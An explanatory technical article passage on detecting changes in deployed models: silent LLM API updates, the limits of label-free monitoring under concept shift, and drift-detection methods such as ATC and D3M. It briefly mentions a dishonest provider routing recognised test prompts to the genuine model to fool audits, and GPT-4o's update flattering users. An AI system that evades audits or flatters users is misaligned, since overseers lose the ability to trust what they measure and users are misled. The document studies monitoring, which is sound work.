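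*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement with a method called B3IT. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely, and samples at the lowest temperature, the setting that controls randomness. If two tokens' scores differ by Δ, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(Δ/T), where T is the temperature. An update that moves the scores apart by 0.01 changes the ratio from 1 to 1.01 at T = 1, which is nearly impossible to detect. At T = 0.001, the same update changes the ratio from 1 to about 22,000, so one of the two tokens almost never appears.

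Each check samples each of five such prompts three times. An unchanged model has a 1/4 chance of giving the same token all three times on a single prompt, which would look like a change, but only about a one in a thousand chance of doing so on all five. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while model equality testing at the same temperature needed $67 to reach 0.88. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, B3IT found eight lasting changes. One was a switch to an entirely different model, which Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed in its public changelog.

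*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses more requests per check, 800 short ones, and accumulates evidence across checks. It detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the first check after each change, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The system also flagged a provider called Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to different hardware after a machine failed.

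### What fixed prompts miss

Even a sensitive test can miss a fault that affects few requests. When 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong server, a check with 15 independent requests has an 11 percent chance of including at least one of them. A check with 800 requests would include about six, which would barely change the overall distribution. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so one tester might see the fault constantly while another never saw it.

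Fixed prompts also reveal only the changes that affect those prompts. New weights usually change the reply to almost any prompt, which is why the letter "x" works so well. But a one-letter prompt in a new session could not have triggered the Claude Code bug, which required a long session and an idle hour. Tests that check only the first token can miss a change that makes replies shorter.

A dishonest provider can recognise the test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, make the test harder to recognise by sending ordinary user prompts, once each. For every prompt, they generate many replies from a trusted local copy of the model and rank the provider's reply among them by how predictable its words are. If the models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly from lowest to highest. The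 method requires a local copy, so it works only for open-weight models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing on services that resell access to models, warns that a pass applies only to the samples tested and does not certify the service.

An alarm doesn't show whether the replies have become better or worse. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the difference in their coding accuracy. Both a harmless move to new hardware and a harmful update can set off a sensitive test. To tell them apart, someone has to grade the new replies on the tasks that matter to the product. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti (2026) recommends organising such tests by type of risk and blocking an update that fails any of them, because tests aimed at a specific risk can find losses that an overall score averages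 out.

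## What monitoring without labels can and cannot detect

Fixed test prompts can show that a model's replies have changed, but not whether they are right. The same is true of a deployed model's logs, which record what users asked and what the model replied. Label-free monitoring, which uses these logs without the correct answers, can detect many kinds of change. It can't detect when only the correct answers have changed, however much data the logs contain.

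### Why the logs stay the same

As before, let q(r|x) be the probability that the deployed system gives reply r to input x. If nobody changes the model or its sampling settings, q stays the same. The logs then contain pairs with the distribution

P(x,r) = q(r|x) P(x)

and adding up over the inputs gives the earlier formula for P(r), the distribution of replies.

The right answer y appears in neither formula, because the model generates its reply from x alone. If P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same, the distributions of inputs, outputs and input-output pairs do not change.

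Under pure concept shift, the correct replies change but the distribution of prompts does not. If the model is also unchanged, the logged prompts and replies have the same distribution as before. The same is true of anything a team computes from these logs, such as reply length, topic mix, the model's confidence, or the grades of an unchanged LLM judge given only the prompt and reply. An alarm based on any of these therefore goes off exactly as often as it would if nothing had changed.

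Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a version of this limit for models that rank stocks. The proof uses a bound that goes back to the statistician Lucien Le Cam. For any alarm computed from N inputs,

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ δ_N

where δ_N is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of N inputs, meaning half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. When the share of messages with links rises from 24 to 45 percent, δ₁ is 0.21, and δ_N approaches 1 as the number of messages grows. Under pure concept shift, δ_N is zero for every N, so collecting more data doesn't help.

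Sanderink also tried this on an image classifier, using batches of 10,000 images. A measure built from scores for individual images separated corrupted batches from normal ones with an AUC of 0.955. When only the labels changed, the AUC was exactly 0.500, the same as guessing.

The outputs alone can show no more change than the inputs that produced them:

½ Σ |P_new(r) − P_old(r)| ≤ ½ Σ |P_new(x) − P_old(x)|

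The left side sums over replies and the right side over inputs. A rise in one input and a fall in another can cancel out if both lead to the same reply, but they can't change the replies by more than the inputs changed. Suppose a shop's customers switch from asking its chatbot about returning shoes to asking about returning hats. If the chatbot answers "Yes, within 30 days" to both, its outputs stay the same even though the inputs have changed completely.

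This inequality compares complete distributions, but a team has only a limited sample. A handful of output categories can be easier to track in that sample than millions of different prompts, so an output monitor may raise an alarm before an input monitor does.

### Error rates for the fraud filter

Suppose the filter in the earlier fraud example uses the rule "flag a message if it contains a link". The four tables give its error rate in each case:

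| | Share flagged | Fine but flagged | Fraud but missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 24% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| Prior probability shift | 45% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Covariate shift | 45% | 15.0% | 2.9% | 17.9% |
| Concept shift | 24% | 19.2% | 15.2% | 34.4% |

The logs are identical under prior probability shift and covariate shift. In both cases, 45 percent of messages have a link and the filter flags all of them. But the error rates differ, and most errors are missed fraud under prior probability shift (two thirds) and false flags under covariate shift (more than four fifths). A team that guesses the wrong shift might make the filter stricter when it should make it more lenient.

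Under concept shift, the filter flags 24 percent of messages, as in training, but its error rate has almost tripled. If the team assumes nothing about how P(y|x) may have changed, the logs are consistent with any error rate from 0 to 100 percent.

### When unlabelled data determine accuracy

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives the general condition in Proposition 1. When an analyst knows the whole joint distribution in training and the whole distribution of inputs in use, a classifier's accuracy in use is identifiable if and only if this knowledge, together with the assumptions about the shift, leaves just one possible P(y|x) in use.

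One direction of the proof is short. If only one P(y|x) is possible, the analyst can multiply it by P(x) to get the joint distribution and calculate any classifier's error.

For the other direction, suppose two different versions of P(y|x) both fit everything the analyst knows. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that, on each input where the versions disagree, predicts a label that is less likely under the first version than under the second. This classifier has a higher error rate if the first version is true than if the second is. The analyst can't tell which error rate is correct, because the available information fits both versions.

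The proof shows that the analyst can't determine the accuracy of every classifier, but it may still be possible for some. Suppose the analyst knows from an outside source that 20 percent of messages are still fraud, but not which ones. Many versions of P(y|x) fit this information, and a filter that never flags anything has an error rate of 20 percent under all of them.

Covariate shift and prior probability shift both satisfy the proposition's condition. Under covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same as in training, provided that the inputs in use also occurred in training. Under prior probability shift, the new inputs determine the new class shares if the classes differ enough, and Bayes' rule then gives P(y|x). The fraud filter's error rate is therefore identifiable under either assumption, but the two lead to different values.

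Garg and colleagues conclude in their Corollary 1 that no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift. Their example has two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with different means. After deployment, the inputs come from the same two distributions mixed in new proportions, which could result from either covariate shift or prior probability shift.

For example, suppose a filter gives each message a score and flags scores above 1. Scores are centred on 0 for legitimate messages and 2 for fraudulent ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. In training, 80 percent of messages are legitimate, and the error rate is 15.9 percent. After deployment, the scores follow an equal mixture of the two distributions. If this is prior probability shift, the error rate is still 15.9 percent. If it is covariate shift, the error rate is about 20.5 percent. The distribution of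 scores is the same in both cases, so even an unlimited number of unlabelled messages would not be enough to determine which error rate is correct.

Garg and colleagues say that the two error rates differ for every classifier, but their proof has a sign error in the second of two terms. With the correct sign, the terms can cancel and the error rates can be equal, as they are here if the training data contain equal numbers of fine and fraudulent messages. The corollary still holds, because when the terms don't cancel, a method that works under every shift would have to give two different answers from the same data. Garg and colleagues also propose estimating accuracy from a model's confidence, and accept that this method too must fail under some shifts.

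### A demonstration with loan data

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, applied label-free monitoring to 1.37 million loans made through Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov uses "governance evidence" to mean proof that an automated system is still working as intended. Lenders may wait one to three years to learn whether a borrower defaults, so a monitor that needs no labels would be useful to them.

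Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and monitored it on each later year. Four measures tracked the model's scores, the borrowers' recorded features, the uncertainty of the predictions and the model's confidence. Solozobov then altered the data in three ways: by adding noise to some features, by adding the same noise and also reversing some outcomes, and by reversing outcomes alone. The results for 2013 include two stability indices, which are zero when nothing has changed:

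| Alteration | Index for scores | Index for features | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.029 | 1.890 | Critical |
| Noise in features | 1.211 | 1.944 | Critical |
| Same noise, and 20% of outcomes reversed | 1.211 | 1.944 | Critical |
| 25% of outcomes reversed | 1.029 | 1.890 | Critical |

Reversing outcomes changed none of the measures in any of the ten years, in which the share of reversed outcomes ranged from 3 to 25 percent. When Solozobov combined reversed outcomes with noise, the measures were identical to those for noise alone.

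These zeros were guaranteed because Solozobov's software calculates the measures from features and predictions, not outcomes. Solozobov therefore calls the result a structural verification. It confirms that no outcome data leaked into the monitor, but it adds no evidence for the limit.

The noise also changes P(y|x), so it is not pure covariate shift. If a borrower's recorded income becomes less accurate while the outcome stays the same, recorded income predicts default less well. Solozobov acknowledges this change and treats ignoring it as a standard simplification.

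Two of the works that Solozobov cites in support of the limit do not support it in the way described. The first is *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026), which Solozobov presents as a formal account of cases where the distribution of the inputs stays the same but their relation to the outcome changes. The paper constructs the opposite case.

Conformal test martingales are monitors that do use the true labels. In the paper's version, the monitor scores each new example by how probable its label was given its input, then ranks that score against earlier ones. The ranks are evenly spread if nothing has changed, and the monitor accumulates evidence of a change whenever they are not.

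In the paper's example, x and y were correlated so that y was on average half of x. The average x then jumped from 0 to 20 and the average y from 0 to 10. This was covariate shift, because the inputs changed greatly but y was still on average half of x. The monitor raised no alarm, and the predictions remained as accurate as before. When both averages instead moved to 2, the change was harmful because y was no longer half of x on average. The monitor detected this change, and its measure of evidence exceeded 10²⁵⁵.

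*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, a follow-up by Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), proves that a monitor of this kind can't detect a shift that preserves the distribution of the score it tracks. To demonstrate this, Hallberg Szabadváry trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits, tracked its confidence in its top answer, and then replaced each digit with a handwritten letter that had produced nearly the same confidence. The monitor raised no alarm, although the classifier was now labelling letters as digits.

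This too was a change in the inputs, and anyone who looked at the images would have noticed it. The letters also had to be chosen to match, since a random selection quickly set off the alarm. But a team that reduces its logs to one number, such as average confidence, could miss a change like this.

The second of these works is *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, by Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024). They state in their definitions that such detectors can't find a change in P(y|x) unless P(x) changes too, because the detectors have access only to the inputs. Solozobov says that their benchmark, which tested seven detectors on 11 real data streams, confirms this limit. But the limit follows from the formula for P(x,r) and doesn't depend on the benchmark's results.

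### Which signals reveal which changes

The next table shows what each source of information can reveal, given enough data. The labelled sample is a random sample of current traffic, including the model's replies, with correct answers that someone has recently checked. The team compares it with an older sample of the same kind.

| Change | Inputs | Outputs | Inputs and outputs together | Fixed test prompts | Labelled sample |
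|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prior probability shift | Yes, if the classes have different inputs | Sometimes | Same as inputs | No | Yes |
| Concept shift | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Model change | No | Sometimes | Yes, for comparable prompts | Yes, if it affects those prompts | Yes |
| Covariate and concept shift | Covariate shift only | Covariate shift, sometimes | Covariate shift only | No | Both |
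| Covariate shift and model change | Covariate shift only | Sometimes, but can't separate them | Both, for comparable prompts | Model change only | Both |
| Concept shift and model change | No | Model change, sometimes | Model change only | Model change only | Both |

**Covariate shift.** The inputs change by definition, although a poorly chosen measure can miss the change, as perplexity did in Seegmiller and Preum's study. The outputs may stay the same, as in the example of shoes and hats. Monitoring the outputs together with the inputs reveals no further shift, because q is fixed. Fixed test prompts reveal nothing, because an unchanged model answers them as it did before. A labelled sample shows the new inputs and lets the team check that similar inputs still have the same right answers.

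**Prior probability shift.** With two classes, the change in the inputs is

P_new(x) − P_old(x) = (π_new − π_old) × [P(x|fraud) − P(x|fine)]

where π is the share of fraud. In the fraud example this is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.21, which is the rise in links from 24 to 45 percent. If fraudulent and honest senders wrote identical messages, the bracket would be zero and the inputs would not change. Similarly, the share of flagged messages changes only if the filter flags the two classes at different rates.

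The inputs can sometimes rule out prior probability shift as the sole cause. Only 80 percent of fraudulent messages contain links, so a change in the fraud rate alone could not raise the share of all messages with links to 90 percent. But the inputs can't rule out covariate shift, which allows any change in how often existing kinds of input occur.

Fixed test prompts cannot detect concept shift, even if the team has stored the correct answer to each one. If a shop cuts its return period from 30 to 14 days, a chatbot that still says 30 days will score 100 percent against answers stored before the change. To detect the shift, the team needs labels from after the change.

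The error rate measured on those labels is not enough to identify concept shift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift detection, describes the relationship between a model's loss and a change in P(y|x) as vague. The fraud filter's error rate rises under covariate shift, even though P(y|x) stays the same. It can also stay at 12 percent when P(y|x) changes. For example, if the probability of fraud rises from 0.67 to 0.83 given a link, and from about 0.05 to 0.11 given no link, false flags fall by 4 percentage points and missed fraud rises by 4. The team therefore has to compare the labels separately for each kind of input.

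Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, expresses this comparison as a sum:

I(Z; X,Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X)

Z is the period an example comes from, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the period from the data. The first term on the right measures the change in the inputs and requires no labels. The second term measures the change in the right answers for given inputs, so it is zero under covariate shift and positive under concept shift.

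If the old and new inputs hardly overlap, however, the second term is close to zero whether or not the rule has changed, because the inputs alone are enough to identify the period. Oda's monitor then reports the two periods as incomparable. The labelled-sample column in the table has the same limitation. This is serious for long prompts that never repeat, unless the team can group them sensibly.

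Oda tested several detectors on artificial data streams of 20,000 examples, with a change halfway through. A detector that used only the inputs found the covariate shift but missed every pure concept shift. Oda's own monitor used labels and detected both. When the labels arrived 1,000 or 2,000 examples late, it detected concept shift exactly that much later, but the delay did not affect its detection of covariate shift.

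**Model change.** A new model doesn't alter what users ask at first, though they may later adapt to it. The mix of replies can also stay the same, for instance if a chatbot starts approving some late returns and refusing an equal number of timely ones. Comparing replies to similar prompts from before and after the change would reveal this. But if the prompts grouped as similar have also changed, such as from writing short scripts to debugging, the comparison could mistake a covariate shift for a model change.

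*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) says that monitoring without labels can detect covariate shift and mixtures of covariate and concept shift. This is correct if "detect" means that the monitor raises an alarm. In Solozobov's data, though, the measures were the same for the mixture as for feature noise alone, so the alarm is not evidence that the right answers have changed.

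Covariate shift and model change are easier to separate, because the first can be detected from the inputs and the second by rerunning fixed test prompts. Fixed test prompts can be misleading when a model change coincides with concept shift. Suppose a provider updates its model to reflect a new tenancy law. The answers to the test prompts no longer match the stored ones, but only current labels would show that the new answers are better.

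### How the right answers can reach the logs

The limit is strict only if the inputs stay the same and the monitor receives no other information about the world. Real deployments often violate one or both conditions, so the limit is less severe in practice than the table suggests.

A change in the world usually changes what people ask. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that detectors without labels rely on this by assuming that inputs and right answers often change together. After the shop shortens its return period, some customers will ask "Is it still 30 days?", and the team can use a rise in such questions to decide where to look. The team can't tell from the rise whether the chatbot's answers are wrong, because a big sale could cause a similar rise with no change in policy. Customers who haven't heard about the new policy are most at risk, and they ask the same questions as before.

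Some changes barely affect the inputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) gives the example of a city-centre flat that lost value during the pandemic although the flat had not changed. A program that estimates prices from size and location would receive the same description and give the same estimate. The mix of flats for sale might also change, but that would not reveal the new prices.

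Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, propose counting the inputs that fall near a classifier's decision boundary, where it is least certain. They say that this count tracks changes in P(y|x) "vicariously". It can do so when new kinds of input arrive that fall near the boundary. But the count depends only on the inputs and the fixed classifier, so it stays the same under pure concept shift.

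The same objection applies to Solozobov's suggestion that disagreement between models could reveal concept shift when the features have not changed. If both models are fixed, how often they disagree depends only on the inputs. Retraining the second model on recent labelled data could make it start to disagree with the first, but then the new information would come from those labels.

User corrections are more informative. A customer who is refused a refund may return to the chat and write, "You told me I had 30 days." That message is an input that contains information about the right answer to an earlier question. Suppose 10 percent of customers who get a wrong answer complain, and 1 percent of those who get a right one also do. When the policy change makes a quarter of the answers wrong, the complaint rate rises from 1 percent to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10, or 3.25 percent.

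This is a useful warning but a poor estimate of the error rate, because complaints would also rise if customers became less patient. Some errors produce few complaints. If the shop lengthened its return period and the chatbot kept telling people they were too late, most would keep the shoes and never learn that the answer was wrong. Users may even welcome a bad reply, as they did when OpenAI's GPT-4o update flattered them.

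Results from tools can serve the same purpose. If a software library removes a function and a coding agent still uses it, the agent's next input contains an error message. Code that runs without an error may still not do what the user wanted. If a search tool returns the shop's old policy, the result contains no information about the new one.

Sanderink's tests of a stock-ranking model show how much even partial or late outcomes can help. Averages of the model's uncertainty scores distinguished good from bad trading days with an AUC of only about 0.55, while an index based on how well its past rankings had performed reached 0.72. For one set of events, alarms based on partial returns, which are available before the forecast period ends, came a median of 25 trading days earlier than alarms from the slower outcome-based measure. The tests used historical data on at most 100 stocks, so the exact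 figures may not carry over to other settings.

An LLM judge can also supply labels if it has current information. Suppose a judge grades the chatbot's September answers using the August policy. It marks none of them wrong, because its grades depend only on the prompt, the reply and an unchanged document. Given the September policy, it can identify the quarter of the answers that are wrong. This doesn't overcome the limit on monitoring without labels, because the new policy contains the right answers.

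Such a judge can check only what its information covers. With the return policy in its prompt, it can find errors about return periods but not about a delivery charge that changed the same week. If it searches the web, its grades are only as current as the pages it finds. A judge with no outside information may well have the same outdated information as the chatbot, especially if the two models were trained on similar text.

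The remaining option is to have people label some of the traffic. Sethi and Kantardzic estimate that labelling just 0.5 percent of the 500 million tweets sent each day would cost $50,000 a day and require about 350 workers. But the number of labels needed to estimate an error rate hardly depends on the amount of traffic. With 200 randomly chosen messages, an estimated error rate of 12 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points, so a rise to 34.4 percent would be obvious. Detecting a smaller rise, from 12 to 14 percent, with 80 percent probability and a false alarm rate of 5 percent takes about 4,400 labels from each period.

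### Alarms for harmless changes

Label-free monitoring can also raise an alarm when the model is working as well as before or better. If the share of messages with links falls from 24 to 10 percent and P(y|x) stays the same, the fraud filter's error rate drops from 12 to about 8 percent, but an input monitor would still report a large shift.

With enough data, a monitor will also detect changes too small to matter. With a million messages from each period, a rise in links from 24.0 to 24.2 percent is statistically significant. Under covariate shift, that rise would increase the filter's error rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every statistical test found a highly significant change, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

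Sethi and Kantardzic measured the problem on artificial data with 20 features, five of which were irrelevant to the right answer. Changing those five raised a standard measure of distance between the old and new inputs from 0 to 0.22, while the classifier's error rate stayed the same. The error rate was still unchanged when 11 features had been altered and the distance had reached 0.35. Altering one more feature raised the error rate by 50 percentage points. A team monitoring only the distance could not have predicted this jump.

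They also compared detectors on four security datasets, including spam and phishing. They counted an alarm as false if fresh labels showed no significant loss of accuracy. A detector based on the distribution of the inputs raised 12 alarms, seven of them false. One version of their method, which counts inputs near the decision boundary, raised six, two of them false. Taking the classifier into account may therefore avoid some false alarms, though these numbers are small.

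In Solozobov's loan data, the alert level was "critical" every year from 2011, even when the data was unaltered. We can't call these alarms false, because the borrowers had changed and the default rate rose from 13 percent in 2009 to 27 percent in 2017. But the monitor would have given the same alerts whether or not the 2008 model was still accurate. Once the alert reached its highest level, the monitor also could not indicate further damage.

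A team with labels can still make needless repairs if it looks only at the error rate. In Oda's tests, detectors that tracked errors raised alarms under pure covariate shift. The model may indeed be making more mistakes when this happens, but Oda points out that retraining is the wrong repair. Retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels on the covariate-shift data and raised accuracy from 89.4 to 89.6 percent. On one of the streams with a real concept shift, the same policy raised accuracy from 60.4 to 86.2 percent.

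## Methods for detecting harmful shift, and how well they work

Operators want an alarm that goes off when a model starts making more mistakes, but not when a change is harmless. The simplest monitors only compare new logs with old ones. A team that has graded examples from before the shift can also estimate whether accuracy has fallen, then check that estimate by having people grade new outputs.

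### Comparing old data with new

Exact inputs rarely repeat, so a two-sample test on images or text needs a simpler description of each input. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several such descriptions for images. One was the list of class probabilities that the trained classifier gives each image. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new probabilities. If 40 percent of old images and 55 percent of new ones get a probability below 0.7, the gap is at least 0.15. Ten classes require ten tests, so to keep the overall false alarm rate at or below 5 percent, the method raises an alarm only if at least one p-value is below 0.005.

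Rabanser and colleagues compared methods for detecting shift by adding noise to images, removing part of a class and making other changes, with samples of 10 to 10,000 images. Testing the classifier's outputs worked best overall. Lipton's group had designed that approach for prior probability shift, but it also detected many other kinds of shift.

Another version trains a second classifier to tell old data from new. If it beats chance on examples it has not trained on, the data have changed. It also identifies the examples that look most unlike the old ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling those and checking the deployed model's accuracy on them. If a chatbot's users had started attaching spreadsheets, those conversations would probably be among the examples identified. This method can find a harmful change with little labelling, but accuracy on the most unusual examples can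 differ greatly from accuracy on all traffic.

For text, the usual description is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, used embeddings as follows:

1. Convert a baseline set of texts into embeddings and divide them into k clusters of similar texts.
2. Record the share of baseline texts in each cluster.
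3. Assign each new text to the cluster with the nearest centre, and record the new shares.
4. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old shares P and the new shares Q.

With M as the average of P and Q, the divergence is

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of cluster shares runs from 0 bits when the shares are identical to 1 bit when the two sets have no clusters in common. If coding prompts form one cluster and all other prompts another, a rise in coding from 20 to 60 percent of traffic gives a divergence of about 0.12 bits.

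Gupta and colleagues tried six kinds of embedding on three datasets. Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI models detected the shifts well, while the older Word2Vec detected them poorly. Using more than about ten clusters added little sensitivity. But broad clusters can hide changes inside them, such as the move from short scripts to debugging described earlier.

They also describe a live deployment on 1.3 million search queries from an online design platform. In the fifth week, the monitor flagged a lasting change, most of which came from a single cluster of queries that were gibberish or not in English. The cause was a change in how the data pipeline handled such queries. The monitor had detected a real change in the data, but the divergence alone could not show whether search results had got worse. The experiments measured sensitivity to drift but not false alarms. Four of the five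 authors worked for Fiddler AI, which sells the monitoring product.

The same approach works on replies. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a test for whether two system prompts lead a model to answer differently. The tester sends each question several times under both system prompts, averages the embeddings of each set of replies, and measures how similar the two averages are. A permutation test then shows whether they differ by more than chance. Because the method compares only averages, it can miss some changes. If a model that used to give neutral replies about a politician starts praising and attacking the politician equally often, the average could stay almost the same.

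*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) reports an effect size as well as a p-value, which helps when a large sample makes a trivial change statistically significant. It assumes that if people judge two pairs of replies equally similar, the embeddings in each pair are equally far apart. This may not hold for "You can return them" and "You can't return them", which have opposite meanings but may have close embeddings because they differ by one short word.

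*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) uses nearest neighbours instead of averages. It pools the old and new samples and counts the old points whose nearest neighbour is also old. With 100 old prompts and 50 new ones from the same distribution, we would expect a count of about 66, since 99 of the other 149 prompts are old. If the new prompts are all about something else, the count rises towards 100. The test was competitive with established ones at spotting machine-written text and hallucinations. Those tasks compare the model's internal representations of a prompt and a response, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well the test would detect shift in monthly logs.

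Different measures respond to different changes. Seegmiller and Preum also list average minimum distance, which estimates the smallest distance between two sets of embeddings. It should respond to a new kind of prompt but hardly at all when the share of coding prompts triples, because each new coding prompt still resembles an old one.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A team with old labels can try to predict accuracy on the new data directly. Garg and colleagues, who proved that no such method works under every shift, also proposed one that often works in practice, called average thresholded confidence (ATC):

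1. Run the classifier on labelled examples from before the shift and record its error rate.
2. Find the confidence threshold for which the share of examples below it equals that error rate.
3. Run the classifier on unlabelled new data. The share below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a classifier makes 140 mistakes on 1,000 labelled texts, and 140 of those texts have a confidence below 0.62. If 22 percent of new texts fall below 0.62, the method estimates an error rate of 22 percent. The low-confidence texts need not be the ones the classifier got wrong, because the method matches only the totals. It assumes that the share of texts below 0.62 still equals the error rate after the shift.

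Garg and colleagues compared ATC with two simpler estimates. One treats the classifier's average confidence as its accuracy, and the other treats the rate at which two separately trained classifiers disagree as the error rate. The figures are average errors in the estimate, in percentage points:

| Data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (text) | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
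| Online comments (text) | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet photographs, newly collected | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Living things, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but its errors were large when known classes contained new kinds of examples. This weakness matters for a chatbot because its users keep asking new kinds of questions. Even the 7-point error on online comments is large enough to hide a rise in the error rate from 5 to 8 percent.

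*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) combines twelve signals, including the highest class probability and the gap between the top two. A logistic regression trained on labelled examples uses these signals to estimate the probability that a prediction is correct. The filter averages this probability separately over the old test data and the new data, then compares the averages with a non-inferiority test. The test assumes that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin, and the filter declares the model "suitable" only if the data contradict that assumption. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive". When the sample is small, the filter therefore tends to withhold approval, whereas an ordinary test for a difference would tend to raise no alarm.

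On satellite images, accuracy fell by more than 3 percentage points in about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments, and the filter did not classify the model as suitable in any of those 8,400. On online comments, its decisions were correct 93 percent of the time. However, all the comments came from the original distribution, so this result shows that the filter can distinguish easier batches of text from harder ones, but not that it works on text from a new source.

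The filter's guarantee requires the estimated probabilities to be accurate on the new data too, which the team can't check without labels. Pouget and colleagues recommend occasionally labelling a small sample and adjusting the margin. Suppose the team tolerates a 5-point fall in accuracy, and the estimates are accurate on the old data but 8 points too high on the new data. After the adjustment, the new data passes only if its estimated accuracy is at least 3 points higher than the old data's. Pouget and colleagues limit the method to classification and covariate shift.

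### Predicting errors one by one

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input. These predictions can be inaccurate as long as the second model can usually pick out the inputs with the largest errors. The researchers therefore use labelled data to choose a threshold for predicted error, then track the share of new inputs that exceed it.

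Suppose the predictor flags 10 percent of the old inputs, made up of 8 percent that have large errors and 2 percent that are false flags. If it later flags 25 percent of the new inputs, at least 23 percent of the new inputs have large errors, provided that false flags still make up no more than 2 percent of all inputs. That limit on false flags is the main assumption, and a change in the inputs can break it, as the crime novels did for the harm judge.

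The alarm uses a confidence sequence, a bound that holds at all steps simultaneously with a stated probability. The team can therefore check it after each new input without the buildup of false alarms that repeated ordinary tests would cause. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas had used the same kind of bound in a 2022 method that needs a label for every input.

On artificial shifts in four datasets, the method caught 83 percent of harmful shifts, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. A shift counted as harmful if the same test raised an alarm when it had access to the true errors. Amoukou and colleagues also used US census data, training a model for each state on 2014 data and applying each model to other states and to years up to 2018. The method caught 48 percent of the harmful shifts in this data, and 1.9 percent of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which tracked the average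 predicted error, caught 1 percent of the harmful shifts.

### Disagreement between models

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement to ignore harmless shifts. Many classifiers can fit the same training data about equally well. If they also agree on the new inputs, the training data probably settle the answers there. If they disagree, the deployed classifier may be guessing. Their method, D3M, has three stages:

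1. **Train.** The last layer of the classifier learns a distribution of possible predictions for each input, so that sampling from it produces slightly different versions of the classifier.
2. **Calibrate.** On a batch of ordinary data, measure how often each version disagrees with the main classifier, and record the highest rate. Repeat this for many batches.
3. **Deploy.** Find the highest rate for a batch of new data. Raise an alarm if it is above, say, 90 percent of the recorded rates.

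The next table shows how often three methods detected shifts that had reduced accuracy. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, needs the original training data and further training during deployment. The last column gives results for the test on classifier outputs that Rabanser and colleagues found most effective.

| Data | New examples | D3M | Detectron | Classifier outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
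| Heart disease records | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% |
| Heart disease records | 50 | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| Everyday photographs | 10 | 40% | 37% | 7% |
| Everyday photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 99% | 96% | 87% |

D3M does about as well as Detectron and takes less compute to run, but its results vary a lot. On the heart disease records, its detection rate fell to 25 percent with 20 examples, and the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points with 50 examples.

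The test on hospital records is more relevant to false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on pre-2018 records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days, and applied it to records from each later half-year. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to other age groups, performance fell clearly and every method detected the drop.

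The proof behind D3M assumes that the right answers have not changed. Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of error, because the main classifier may be right when the other versions disagree with it, and all the versions may make the same mistake.

### What is confidence in a long answer?

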